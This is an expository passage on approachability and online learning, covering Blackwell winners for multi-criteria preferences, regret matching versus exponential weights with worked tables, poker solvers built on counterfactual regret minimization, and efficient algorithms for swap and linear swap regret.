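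With one criterion and a target of at least one half, the minimax theorem guarantees a mixture at distance zero, the von Neumann winner. With several criteria, such a mixture may not exist, and the Blackwell winner depends on the norm. Bhatia and colleagues allow any norm in the definition but use ℓ∞ for their main statistical result and their experiment. They also prove that for some targets, no weighted sum of the criteria singles out the Blackwell winner.

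To estimate the winner, they compare random pairs of options on random criteria and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With n options and k criteria, about n²k/ε² comparisons are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, to find a mixture whose worst-case ℓ∞ distance is within ε of the best possible. For the target of at least one half on every criterion, they prove a lower bound that matches up to the logarithm once the sample is large. The required number of comparisons grows linearly with k, whereas the bounds for reachable constraints depended on k only through its logarithm. In that setting each round revealed every loss, but here each comparison covers a single criterion.

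Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with simulated self-driving cars. In the first phase, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared five driving policies, A to E, on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and also said which car they would rather ride in. The cautious policy C was the overall von Neumann winner, and it also won under all nine weighted sums of the criteria they tried. The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and they computed an ℓ∞ Blackwell winner for each. The winner for the first set, R1, spread its weight over all five policies. The winner for the second, R2, put 65% of its weight on E and 31% on C.

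In the second phase, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. R2 beat Policy C, with 66% preferring it (p = 0.0298), but R1 lost, with 71% preferring C, so the result depended heavily on the target set. Since the researchers tried two mixtures, a cautious reader might double the p-value to about 0.06. The study also didn't compare ℓ∞ with any other norm.

There is also reason to doubt the method's assumption that a mixture's score on each criterion is the weighted average of its components' scores. Under that assumption, and based on the first-phase data, both mixtures should win about 44% of comparisons with C on conservativeness, but in the second phase R1 won 20% and R2 won 71%. One possible reason is that the simulated car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so people judged a car that changed its style during the drive, which may look quite different from a car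 that follows one randomly chosen policy throughout.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ℓ∞ winner to fine-tuning language models, where a judge model compares answers on a checklist of criteria. If the target is a score of at least q on every criterion, with q at least one half, the ℓ∞ winner maximizes its lowest score over all criteria and rivals. Changing q shifts every ℓ∞ distance by the same amount, so the winner is the same for any such q. Under the Euclidean norm, the choice can change with q. In the five-coordinate example, tightening every limit by 0.1 moves the ℓ2 choice from 0.2 to 0.14 but leaves the ℓ∞ choice at 0.5.

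A rival chosen freely to exploit the weakest criterion can make every model look bad, so Zhang and colleagues penalize rivals that stray far from a reference model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with a version trained on a single overall score from the same judge. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the model trained on its worst criterion scored 49.2, compared with 44.2 for the single-score version and 42.4 before fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, the two trained versions scored 55.4 and 55.3, up from 37.1.

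## Regret against K fixed actions

The constraints so far have limited quantities such as overload, but a constraint can also be a comparison. Suppose the learner has K actions, and in each round the adversary picks losses ℓ = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K) between 0 and 1, one for each action. The learner picks a probability distribution p over the actions before seeing ℓ and suffers the expected loss ⟨p, ℓ⟩. The learner wants to do about as well as the best single action in hindsight. Researchers call this the experts problem because the actions may be the recommendations of K advisers.

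### Regret as an ℓ∞ distance

The regret vector r(p, ℓ) has the coordinates

rᵢ = ⟨p, ℓ⟩ − ℓᵢ.

Coordinate i of the payoff vector, rᵢ, is the learner's loss in that round minus the loss of action i. Let Rᵢ be the sum of rᵢ over T rounds. The learner's regret is the largest Rᵢ. Fixed mixtures of actions don't need their own coordinates, because a mixture's total loss is a weighted average of the actions' total losses and so is never below the smallest of them.

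Now treat r as the loss vector of an approachability game whose target S is the nonpositive orthant. The ℓ∞ distance from the average regret vector r̄ to S is its largest positive coordinate, or zero if there is none, so

max(0, maxᵢ Rᵢ) = T · dist(r̄, S).

Dann and colleagues define regret as the left side. The truncation at zero matters only if the learner does better than every fixed action, which can happen if it switches actions at the right moments. For the investor who split a budget evenly while the two funds lost (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the total regrets are 0.5 and −0.5. The average regret vector is about (0.17, −0.17), and multiplying its ℓ∞ distance from the target set by three, the number of rounds, gives the regret of 0.5.

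The ℓ∞ norm suits a maximum over benchmarks because the learner could have switched to only one action. Suppose the learner loses 0.6 per round on average and has 100 actions. If one action loses 0.5 and the others lose 0.6, the distance to the orthant is 0.1 in every norm. If all 100 lose 0.5, the Euclidean distance is 1 and the ℓ1 distance is 10, but switching would still have reduced the learner's loss by only 0.1 per round. A Euclidean guarantee therefore bounds the regret, but the bound may be loose.

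### An oracle in closed form

The response condition holds, since a learner who knows ℓ can play the cheapest action and make every coordinate of r nonpositive. The halfspace oracle, which in other games may have to solve a linear program, needs only a division here. Let θ be a vector of nonnegative weights with sum s > 0, and let the learner play p = θ/s. Then

⟨θ, r⟩ = s·⟨p, ℓ⟩ − ⟨θ, ℓ⟩ = ⟨θ, ℓ⟩ − ⟨θ, ℓ⟩ = 0.

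The scalar loss is exactly zero for every list ℓ. If θ = 0, any action will do.

The average overshoot is always zero here, so the distance equals the optimizer's regret divided by T. In other games the distance can be smaller than that. When the weights sum to 1, p and θ are the same vector, so choosing a direction is the same problem as choosing an action.

### Two regularizers, two algorithms

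With the entropy regularizer, the optimizer chooses weights that sum to 1 and maximize

η·Σ θᵢRᵢ − Σ θᵢ·ln θᵢ.

At the maximum, the derivative ηRᵢ − ln θᵢ − 1 must be the same for every i, so θᵢ is proportional to exp(ηRᵢ). Here Rᵢ is the learner's total loss minus the total loss Lᵢ of action i. The learner's loss contributes the same factor to every weight and cancels, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ). This is exponential weights, which game theorists often call Hedge.

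Blackwell's algorithm uses the Euclidean projection instead, so its steering direction is the positive part of the average regret vector, which the oracle divides by its sum. The learner therefore plays

pᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ) / Σⱼ max(0, Rⱼ),

or anything at all if no regret is positive. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published this rule in 2000 under the name regret matching. It has no step size, since any factor that multiplies θ cancels in the division.

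Regret matching⁺, a 2014 variant that Tammelin found as a heuristic, resets negative totals to zero after every round. An action with a long bad record can then return after only a few good rounds, and Farina gives this as the reason the variant performs better in practice. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) derives both rules from standard optimizers with the squared Euclidean norm as regularizer. Minimizing the regularized sum of all past losses gives regret matching. Online mirror descent, which moves from its current point and projects back onto the nonnegative weights, gives regret matching⁺.

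### Four rounds by hand

Let K = 3 and start both algorithms from equal probabilities. Regret matching proceeds as follows.

| Round | Losses ℓ | Probabilities p | Expected loss | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0, 0.3) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.4 | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 1 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.9, 0.6) |
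| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.5, 1.2) |

In round 3, for instance, the steering direction is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the regret vector, whose coordinates are 0.5 − ℓᵢ, is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Their inner product is −0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0, as the oracle guarantees.

Exponential weights with η = 1 faces the same losses.

| Round | Losses ℓ | Probabilities p | Expected loss | Total regrets afterwards |
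|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0, 0.3) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.40 | (−0.50, 0.40, 0.10) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0.19, 0.47, 0.34) | 0.81 | (0.31, 0.21, −0.09) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.39, 0.35, 0.26) | 0.39 | (−0.30, 0.60, 0.30) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | (0.19, 0.47, 0.34) | 0.47 | (0.16, 0.06, 0.76) |

The third action is the best in hindsight, with a total loss of 1.3. The regret is 1.2 for regret matching and about 0.76 for exponential weights, so the ℓ∞ distances are 0.30 and 0.19. Regret matching stopped playing the first action after one bad round, just before it became the only action with a low loss. Regret matching⁺ would have ended with a regret of 1.19. It does not carry forward the first action's regret of −0.5, so it plays that action with probability 0.67 in round 3, when the action does badly.

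The order reverses if the losses are the same in every round. With losses of (1, 1, 0), regret matching has total regrets of (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) after the first round. It then plays only the third action, so its regret stays at 0.67. Exponential weights with η = 1 shifts its probabilities gradually, and its regret reaches 1.39 after four rounds.

### The guarantees and the lower bound

For a known T, exponential weights with η = √(8·ln K/T) has regret at most √(T·ln K/2). This is half the corresponding bound for d constraints with losses between −1 and 1, because the learner's own loss cancels from the weights and the actions' losses span an interval half as wide. For regret matching, Farina's bound is √T times the largest length of a regret vector. With losses between 0 and 1, that length is at most √(K − 1), so the regret is at most √((K − 1)T). The length reaches this maximum when the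 learner plays an action with loss 1 and every other action has loss 0. For 10,000 rounds, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Actions K | Exponential weights | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 141 |
| 100 | 152 | 995 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 3,160 |

*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) compares the two proofs term by term and shows where the factor K comes from. Each bound is an initial term divided by η, plus η times a weighted sum of squared losses. Regret matching has no η, so its bound holds for every positive value. For exponential weights, the initial term is of order log K and the weights are the learner's probabilities, so rarely played actions add little. For regret matching, the initial term doesn't depend on K, but the weights are K times as large.

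A better proof could not remove this factor. The game with copied constraints, in which Blackwell's algorithm needed so many rounds, is a regret game. If the learner plays the first of two actions with probability p, and the second action costs y more than the first, the regret vector is ((1 − p)y, −py), which is the loss vector of that game. Listing the second constraint many times is the same as giving the learner many identical copies of the second action. The adversary's strategy in that game therefore makes regret matching incur a regret of about √((K − 1)T), which matches the algorithm's upper bound.

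No algorithm can improve on exponential weights by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Suppose an independent fair coin flip sets each action's loss to 0 or 1 in each round. Any learner's expected total loss is then T/2, while for large T and K the best of the K actions has, by chance, a total of about T/2 − √(T·ln K/2). Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(T·log K) in 1997, and *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses it to derive a stronger bound for losses that are occasionally extreme.

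### Hart and Mas-Colell's potentials

Regret matching and exponential weights both belong to a larger class of strategies that, in the long run, leave a player in a repeated game with no regret against any fixed action. Hart and Mas-Colell (2001) obtain this class in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* by generalizing Blackwell's strategy. The class also includes smooth fictitious play, whose best-known version uses exponential weights.

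Each member of the family has a potential function P of the regrets, and the learner plays action i with probability proportional to the derivative of P with respect to Rᵢ. These probabilities make the inner product of the gradient and the new regret vector zero, so to first order the potential doesn't grow. If P is the sum of the squares of the positive regrets, the probabilities are proportional to max(0, Rᵢ), and the rule is regret matching. If P is the sum of exp(ηRᵢ), the rule is exponential weights. The largest regret is not a suitable potential, because its gradient jumps when the action with the largest regret changes.

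Between the two lie the sums of the positive regrets raised to a power q, which make pᵢ proportional to max(0, Rᵢ)^(q−1). After the third round of the first table, with regrets of (0, 0.9, 0.6), the power q = 2 gives the second action a probability of 0.6, and q = 4 gives it 0.77. An argument like Blackwell's, with the ℓq norm in place of the Euclidean one, shows that the regret is at most

√((q − 1)·T) · K^(1/q).

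With q = 2, the bound is √(TK). With q = 2·ln K, the factor K^(1/q) is √e for every K, and the bound is √(e·(2·ln K − 1)·T). For a thousand actions that is about 5.9·√T, compared with 31.6·√T for q = 2 and 1.9·√T for exponential weights. Like regret matching, the rule with q = 2·ln K has no step size, and multiplying all losses by a positive constant doesn't change its probabilities, so it achieves the logarithmic dependence on K without being tuned to the size of the losses.

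### Evidence from solving games

Exponential weights is a better choice than regret matching in the worst case for every K, but the programs that solve large games such as poker mostly use regret matching and its variants.

These programs look for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The computer plays both sides, and each player's losses depend on the other's current strategy. After T rounds, the gap of the two average strategies is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) recall in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that this gap equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. So whichever norm the algorithm uses, the quality of the result depends on each player's largest regret, which the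 ℓ∞ distance measures.

Poker has far too many complete strategies to list. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead runs a separate regret-minimizing algorithm at every decision point and bounds the regret of the whole strategy by a weighted sum of the local regrets. Any algorithm with vanishing regret can be used at each decision point. Farina and colleagues report that CFR⁺, which uses regret matching⁺, contributed to every poker milestone of the preceding decade, including Cepheus, which nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, and Libratus, which beat top professionals at the no-limit game. They also cite a 2017 comparison in which regret matching⁺ outperformed standard optimizers whose regret bounds can grow more slowly with K.

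Farina and colleagues then added predictions. Farina (2021), in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*, gives the general principle. If the learner has a prediction vₜ of each loss vector uₜ, a predictive optimizer with Euclidean regularization keeps the distance to a target cone at or below

(1/T)·√(2·Σ ‖uₜ − vₜ‖²),

which is small if the predictions are accurate. The simplest prediction is that the opponent's next move will produce the same losses as the last one. Predictive regret matching⁺ then counts the most recent regret vector twice when it chooses probabilities, but only once in its running totals.

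Farina and colleagues tested this rule inside CFR on 18 benchmark games, against CFR⁺ and two versions of CFR that give older rounds less weight. All four algorithms needed almost the same computation per iteration. On Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, the predictive version's gap was three to six orders of magnitude smaller after 500 iterations and about ten orders of magnitude smaller after 2,000. On the card game Goofspiel, the advantage was half to one order of magnitude. On an endgame that Libratus had played against professionals, the predictive version did about as well as CFR⁺, and discounted CFR was fastest. The average prediction error was about 10⁻³ in that endgame, compared with 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel. All the competitors were variants of regret matching, so these results show the value of prediction but don't show whether Euclidean steering is better than entropy.

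The same family still led in late 2026. The predictive version is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) compares six solvers from the family on 15 games, using the time each took to bring half the gap down to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. It ranks them on the 33 combinations of game and accuracy that at least three solvers reached. The paper's new variant adds only half of the latest regret vector as a prediction.

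| Solver | First by running time | In the top three | First by iterations | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 14 | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Full prediction | 5 | 21 | 3 | 19 |
| Discounting and prediction | 3 | 11 | 6 | 19 |
| Full prediction, regret length never falls | 0 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Discounting only | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The counts include ties. The ranking varies widely between games. On the pursuit-evasion game, full prediction needed 66 times as many iterations as half prediction to reach 10⁻⁶, but on Battleship it needed 40% as many. The solver that uses only discounting was the fastest on parts of no-limit hold'em but rarely in the top three elsewhere.

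### How a worse bound can go with better results

Part of the answer is that K is small in applications such as limit hold'em, where a player has at most three options at a time (fold, call or raise). For three actions, the two worst-case bounds differ by a factor of less than two, compared with the factor of 17 for a thousand actions.

The opponent is also far from the worst case. Past losses don't help predict what a coin-flipping adversary will do, but an opponent who is also learning tends to change gradually, so the last loss vector is often a good prediction of the next. Both Hedge and regret matching benefit from this. *Hedging in games* (2020) proves that plain exponential weights can have regret of order √T against itself even with two actions. Optimistic Hedge, which adds predictions, keeps regret of order log(mn) for any length of game, where m and n are the players' numbers of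 actions. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, shows that when each player knows the other's number of actions, the best possible order for deterministic algorithms is √(log m · log n) in a broad range of cases, and that optimistic Hedge attains it. Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified regret matching also has bounded regret in self-play, but the constants depend on the game. They leave open whether a bound polynomial in m and n is possible. Entropy therefore keeps its theoretical advantage in self-play, and the success of regret matching needs a further explanation.

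Practical solvers also let the players take turns. The second player responds to the first player's updated strategy, so each of the second player's strategies is played against both an old and a new strategy of the first. The relevant measure is alternating regret, which evaluates each loss vector on the learner's mixtures before and after the update, and compares the sum with twice the loss of the best action. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that the best possible guarantee for this quantity is of order log K and doesn't grow with T. The lower bound of √(T·log K) therefore doesn't apply to solvers that take turns. Taking turns can also determine whether the strategies converge. In a game with four actions per player, Nguyen and colleagues prove that half prediction converges to the equilibrium if the players alternate, whereas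 with simultaneous updates the gap of the current strategies stays above about 0.57 in the long run.

The step size may matter most. If the steady losses (1, 1, 0) from the hand-worked example are divided by 100, regret matching plays exactly as before, and its regret after four rounds is 0.0067. Exponential weights with η = 1 hardly moves away from equal probabilities, and its regret is about 0.027, four times as large. A larger η would correct this, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that tuning the parameter to the game can improve Hedge significantly. But CFR runs a separate algorithm at each decision point, and no single η suits them all, because losses at a point the opponent rarely lets the game reach may be thousands of times smaller than at the first move.

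Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation. They observe that regret matching⁺ behaves like gradient descent whose step size is one over the length of the regret vector, so it adapts to the losses at each decision point. They gave ordinary gradient descent predictions and a step size that adapts to its past prediction errors, then compared it with three regret matching algorithms on six games. It performed about as well as the predictive versions of regret matching, and no algorithm was best on every game. An appropriate step size therefore seems to explain much of regret matching's success. But gradient descent is also Euclidean, and neither this experiment nor the comparison of six solvers included exponential weights with an equally adaptive step size, so it remains unclear how much the Euclidean geometry contributes.

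## Swap regret and exponentially many constraints

Regret against K fixed actions needs only K coordinates, and for small K a Euclidean algorithm can compete with an ℓ∞ one. Swap regret is stricter and has d = K^K coordinates, one for every map from actions to actions. With ten actions, d is ten billion, so a bound that grows like √d is useless, and even an algorithm with a good bound may need too much memory.

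### Replacing every use of an action

A swap function π assigns to each action i a replacement π(i), which may be i itself. Swap regret compares the learner's total loss with what it would have been if the learner had applied the best single swap function to all its past play:

max over π of Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ·(ℓᵢ − ℓ_π(i)),

where p and ℓ are the probabilities and losses of round t. As an example of such a replacement, Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the advice "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead."

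Suppose a learner with two actions starts with action 1 and then always picks the action that had the lower loss in the previous round. The adversary alternates between the losses (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learner picks the wrong action every time and loses 100 in 100 rounds. Playing either action throughout would have lost 50, so the regret against fixed actions is 50. Exchanging the two actions in every round would have reduced the loss to 0, so the swap regret is 100.

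With two actions, swap regret is at most twice the regret against fixed actions (counting negative regret as zero), but with three there is no such limit. Suppose the learner plays actions 1, 2 and 3 in rotation. In each round, the chosen action has loss 0.5, the next one in the rotation has loss 0, and the remaining one has loss 1. After 300 rounds, the learner and each fixed action have a total loss of 150, so the ordinary regret is zero. Replacing each action with the next one would have given a total loss of 0, so the swap regret is 150.

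### Correlated equilibrium and manipulation

Game theorists want low swap regret mainly because of correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws one action for each player from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by deviating from their recommended action while the others follow theirs. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop and has no reason to wait.

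A player can respond differently to each recommendation, so the possible departures are exactly the swap functions. Blum and Mansour state as a theorem that if every player's swap regret after T rounds is at most R, the observed frequencies of joint actions form a correlated equilibrium up to an error of R/T. With more rounds, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, though it need not converge to any one of them.

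Low swap regret also protects a learner against an opponent that tries to exploit the learning process. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call an algorithm non-manipulable if an opponent gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy instead of repeating one mixed action. In two-player games, an algorithm has no swap regret exactly when it is non-manipulable and has no regret against fixed actions.

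### What the logarithm does and does not solve

Each swap function contributes one coordinate to the loss vector,

u_π(p, ℓ) = Σᵢ pᵢ·(ℓᵢ − ℓ_π(i)),

and, as with fixed actions, the swap regret is T times the ℓ∞ distance from the average loss vector to the nonpositive orthant. Playing the cheapest action again answers any known ℓ, so the orthant is approachable.

For a known T, exponential weights on these coordinates has the same bound as on K^K fixed actions. Since ln(K^K) = K·ln K, the swap regret is at most

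√(T·K·ln K/2).

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 339, or 0.034 per round. The Euclidean length of the loss vector can be about 95,000, so Blackwell's bound after 10,000 rounds is about 950, although no violation can exceed 1.

But exponential weights must still store and update K^K weights, or about 10²⁶ with twenty actions. Dann and colleagues point out that Perchet's and Kwon's algorithms for swap regret both require similarly large amounts of computation.

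A shorter list of constraints would save memory. Internal regret, an older measure, considers replacing only one action at a time, which needs K(K − 1) coordinates plus one for making no change. But swap regret can be K times as large as internal regret, so the ℓ∞ bound for the short list only limits swap regret to order K·√(T·log K), which is worse than the bound for the full list by a factor of √K.

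### From K^K coordinates to K²

Dann and colleagues keep all K^K constraints without listing them. Their general reduction replaces the ℓ∞ distance with a pseudonorm of the average products. For swap regret, it works as follows.

1. **Record the products.** Let xᵢⱼ = pᵢℓⱼ, which gives K² numbers per round. The coordinate for π is the sum of all xᵢᵢ minus the sum of all xᵢ,π(i). It is therefore an inner product ⟨v_π, x⟩, where every coefficient in v_π is 1, 0 or −1.
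2. **Replace the distance.** Let x̄ be the average of the products. The pseudonorm is the largest ⟨v_π, x̄⟩ over all π. The best replacement for one action doesn't depend on the others, so it is the sum over i of x̄ᵢᵢ − minⱼ x̄ᵢⱼ. The learner can compute it without going through the swap functions.
3. **Optimize over the hull.** The optimizer picks a direction from the convex hull of the vectors v_π. Each such direction is a weighted average of swap functions, which a K-by-K table Q summarizes. The entry qᵢⱼ is the total weight of the swap functions that replace i by j, so every row sums to 1. The direction itself is the identity matrix minus Q.
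4. **Find the action.** The scalar loss in this direction is Σⱼ ℓⱼ·(pⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢⱼ). The learner makes it zero for every ℓ by choosing p so that pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢⱼ for all j. Such a p always exists. It is a stationary distribution of the random process that moves from i to j with probability qᵢⱼ.

Blum and Mansour had already used a stationary distribution in an efficient algorithm for swap regret. They run K copies of an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm, one for each action. Copy i proposes row i of Q, the learner plays a stationary distribution p of Q, and copy i then receives the losses multiplied by pᵢ. Because p is stationary, the copies' losses add up to the learner's actual loss, so the swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

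### The case of two actions

For K = 2 there are four swap functions, and the reduction saves nothing, but it is small enough to check by hand.

| Swap function | Coordinate | Coefficients of p₁ℓ₁, p₁ℓ₂, p₂ℓ₁, p₂ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Always play 2 | p₁(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Always play 1 | p₂(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) | (0, 0, −1, 1) |
| Exchange 1 and 2 | (p₁ − p₂)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

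The last vector is the sum of the two before it, so the hull is a square with these four corners. Its points are α·(1, −1, 0, 0) + β·(0, 0, −1, 1) with α and β between 0 and 1. Here α is the weight on replacing 1 by 2, and β is the weight on replacing 2 by 1. The stationary distribution is p = (β, α)/(α + β), unless both weights are 0, in which case every p is stationary.

Let A and B be the running totals of p₁(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) and p₂(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁). The swap regret is max(0, A) + max(0, B). If the regularizer is half the squared distance from the center of the square, the optimizer chooses α = ½ + A/2 and β = ½ + B/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

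In the first round α = β = 0.5 and p = (0.5, 0.5). After losses of (1, 0), the totals are A = 0.5 and B = −0.5. The optimizer now picks α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, so p = (0.25, 0.75). If the losses are then (0, 1), both totals become 0.25 and the swap regret is 0.5. The learner who copied the previous round's winner would have had a swap regret of 2.

The dual set must contain the origin, a requirement that the lemma of Dann and colleagues omits in both the preprint and the conference version. The omission doesn't affect swap regret, because the swap function that changes nothing has the zero vector as its coefficients, so the set already contains the origin.

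For regret against two fixed actions, only the middle two rows of the table remain. Their hull is a line segment that does not contain the origin, so the maximum over it can be negative while the distance to the orthant is 0. The regret bounds hold even without the origin, because an optimizer on the smaller set still keeps the largest coordinate below a positive bound, and a distance of 0 is also below that bound.

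### A rate without d and a rate with log d

With a squared Euclidean regularizer, the regret in Dann and colleagues' method is at most of order

(length of the longest coefficient vector) · (size of the learner's action set) · (size of the loss set) · √T.

The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of constraints. For swap regret with K actions, each coefficient vector has at most 2K nonzero entries, so its length is at most √(2K). The loss set has size √K and the action set has constant size, so the bound is of order K√T. Ignoring constants, this is larger than √(TK·ln K) by a factor of about 2 for ten actions and 12 for a thousand.

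The algorithm runs in polynomial time per round under three conditions:

- The possible losses are nonnegative, and for every coordinate some possible loss vector is positive there and zero elsewhere.
- An efficient procedure can tell whether a point belongs to the learner's action set and, if it does not, return a hyperplane that separates it from the set.
- The learner can efficiently compute the largest coordinate of any nonnegative combination of loss vectors.

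The third condition is the most important. It roughly means that a learner who can calculate their regret at the end of a game can also keep it small during the game.

A rate that doesn't depend on d can cover infinitely many constraints. Dann and colleagues give a toy example in which the learner picks points in a unit ball and competes with every rotation and reflection of its own play. This is less demanding than it looks, because a learner who always plays the center has no regret. Rotations and reflections leave the center where it is.

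To recover the logarithmic rate, Dann and colleagues switch to a maximum-entropy regularizer. Several mixtures of swap functions can produce the same direction. With two actions, α = β = 0.5 results from equal weights on all four swap functions, but also from equal weights on two of them, "change nothing" and "exchange." The regularizer assigns to each direction the negative of the highest entropy among the mixtures that produce it. In this example, equal weights on all four functions give the highest entropy.

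An optimizer with this regularizer picks the same directions as exponential weights on the full list, so its regret is also of order √(T·log d). It runs in polynomial time if the learner can compute the highest entropy efficiently, which for very large d requires a method that avoids going through the full list.

Swap regret has such a shortcut because, in the mixture with the highest entropy, each action's replacement is drawn independently. The entropy is then −Σ qᵢⱼ·ln qᵢⱼ, a sum of only K² terms. Minimizing the regularized loss makes qᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−η·Xᵢⱼ), where Xᵢⱼ is the sum of pᵢℓⱼ over the rounds so far.

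Each row of Q therefore comes from applying exponential weights to losses multiplied by pᵢ. This is Blum and Mansour's algorithm with K copies of exponential weights and a common step size. For swap regret, the pseudonorm method thus gives a known algorithm and rate, so it is mainly useful for problems that previously had no efficient algorithm.

### Players with private information

Bayesian swap regret was one such problem. In each round, a player first learns their type, such as whether their costs are high or low, and then chooses an action. A strategy assigns probabilities to the actions for each of C types. In the analogue of a correlated equilibrium, a mediator asks the players for their types and then recommends actions. No player can gain by misreporting a type, ignoring a recommendation, or doing both.

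A deviation therefore assigns each true type a false type and a swap function, which gives C^C·K^(KC) constraints. With three types and three actions, there are 531,441. The ℓ∞ method guarantees regret of order √(T·(C log C + KC·log K)), but it has to maintain a weight for each constraint.

Yishay Mansour and colleagues introduced this kind of regret in 2022, with an algorithm that must solve a system of quadratic equations and isn't known to be efficient. Dann and colleagues show that the learner can find the best deviation one type at a time, by comparing the possible false types and choosing the best replacement for each action. The learner can therefore compute the regret quickly, and the pseudonorm method with the Euclidean regularizer gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order CK·√T, about √(CK) times the best possible. Dann and colleagues leave open whether the learner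 can also compute the maximum-entropy regularizer efficiently here. An efficient method would close the gap.

### Steering by responses

The methods so far choose a direction from a hull of constraints, and Blackwell's algorithm projects onto the target. Both steps can be hard even when the learner can easily respond to a known adversary action. *Response-Based Approachability with Applications to Generalized No-Regret Problems* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2015) builds an algorithm from those responses. The algorithm keeps a vector U, the sum of all past loss vectors minus the sum of a sequence of target points, and does the following in each round.

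1. Solve the scalar game with loss ⟨U, u(p, y)⟩. The solution consists of a minimax action p for the learner, an optimal mixed action y\* for the adversary, and the value V of the game.
2. Play p.
3. Find a response to y\* that puts the loss vector in S, and record this vector s as the new target point.
4. Add the actual loss vector minus s to U.

Whatever the adversary plays, whether or not it is y\*, the minimax action keeps ⟨U, u⟩ at or below V. Against y\*, no learner action achieves less than V, so ⟨U, s⟩ is at least V. The vector u − s therefore has a nonpositive inner product with U, and squaring lengths as in Blackwell's proof shows that the length of U grows at most like √T. Since S is convex, the average target point lies in S. Hence the distance from the average loss vector to S is at most ρ/√T, where ρ is the largest Euclidean distance between two loss vectors.

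Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, compare the hyperplanes that the two algorithms use. Blackwell's hyperplane touches S and has all of S on one side. The response-based hyperplane, ⟨U, x⟩ = V, may cut through S, because only the new target point has to lie on it or on its far side.

The game with loss vector (p, y) and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as target shows the difference. In the direction (2, −1), the largest value of 2p − y on the target is 1, so the touching line is 2p − y = 1. The scalar game has value 0, with p = 0 and y\* = 0, so the response-based line is 2p − y = 0. This line separates all of the target except (0, 0) from the loss vectors that the learner can get by playing 0. The new target point is (0, 0), and the algorithm never has to find the touching line.

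### Linear swap regret

Anagnostides and colleagues use this algorithm for linear swap regret, in which the learner picks a point p from a convex set P with n coordinates. A deviation is a map p ↦ Mp + a, for a matrix M and a vector a, that sends P into itself. If P is the set of probability distributions over n actions, linear swap regret is ordinary swap regret. The shift a is needed because without it a learner could avoid all regret by always playing 0, as in the example with rotations.

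Minimizing regret directly over these maps is computationally intractable for some sets P that the learner can only query through an optimization procedure. The response-based algorithm only has to solve a scalar game and find the point of P with the lowest loss.

Its loss vector contains the products pᵢℓⱼ and the losses ℓ. The target is the convex hull of the vectors the learner would get by answering each ℓ with the best point of P. No map improves on a best point, so no vector in the target has linear swap regret. Outside the target, the regret is at most 2T times the product of the Euclidean distance to the target and the largest Euclidean length of a permitted pair (M, a).

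Regret doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates, but both Euclidean lengths do. Suppose P is the rectangle [−1, 1] × [−100, 100] and the losses are scaled so that ⟨ℓ, p⟩ lies between −1 and 1. The longest loss vector and the longest (M, a) then both have length about 100, so the product of their lengths is about 10,000. Dividing the second coordinate by 100 reduces this product to about 2.4.

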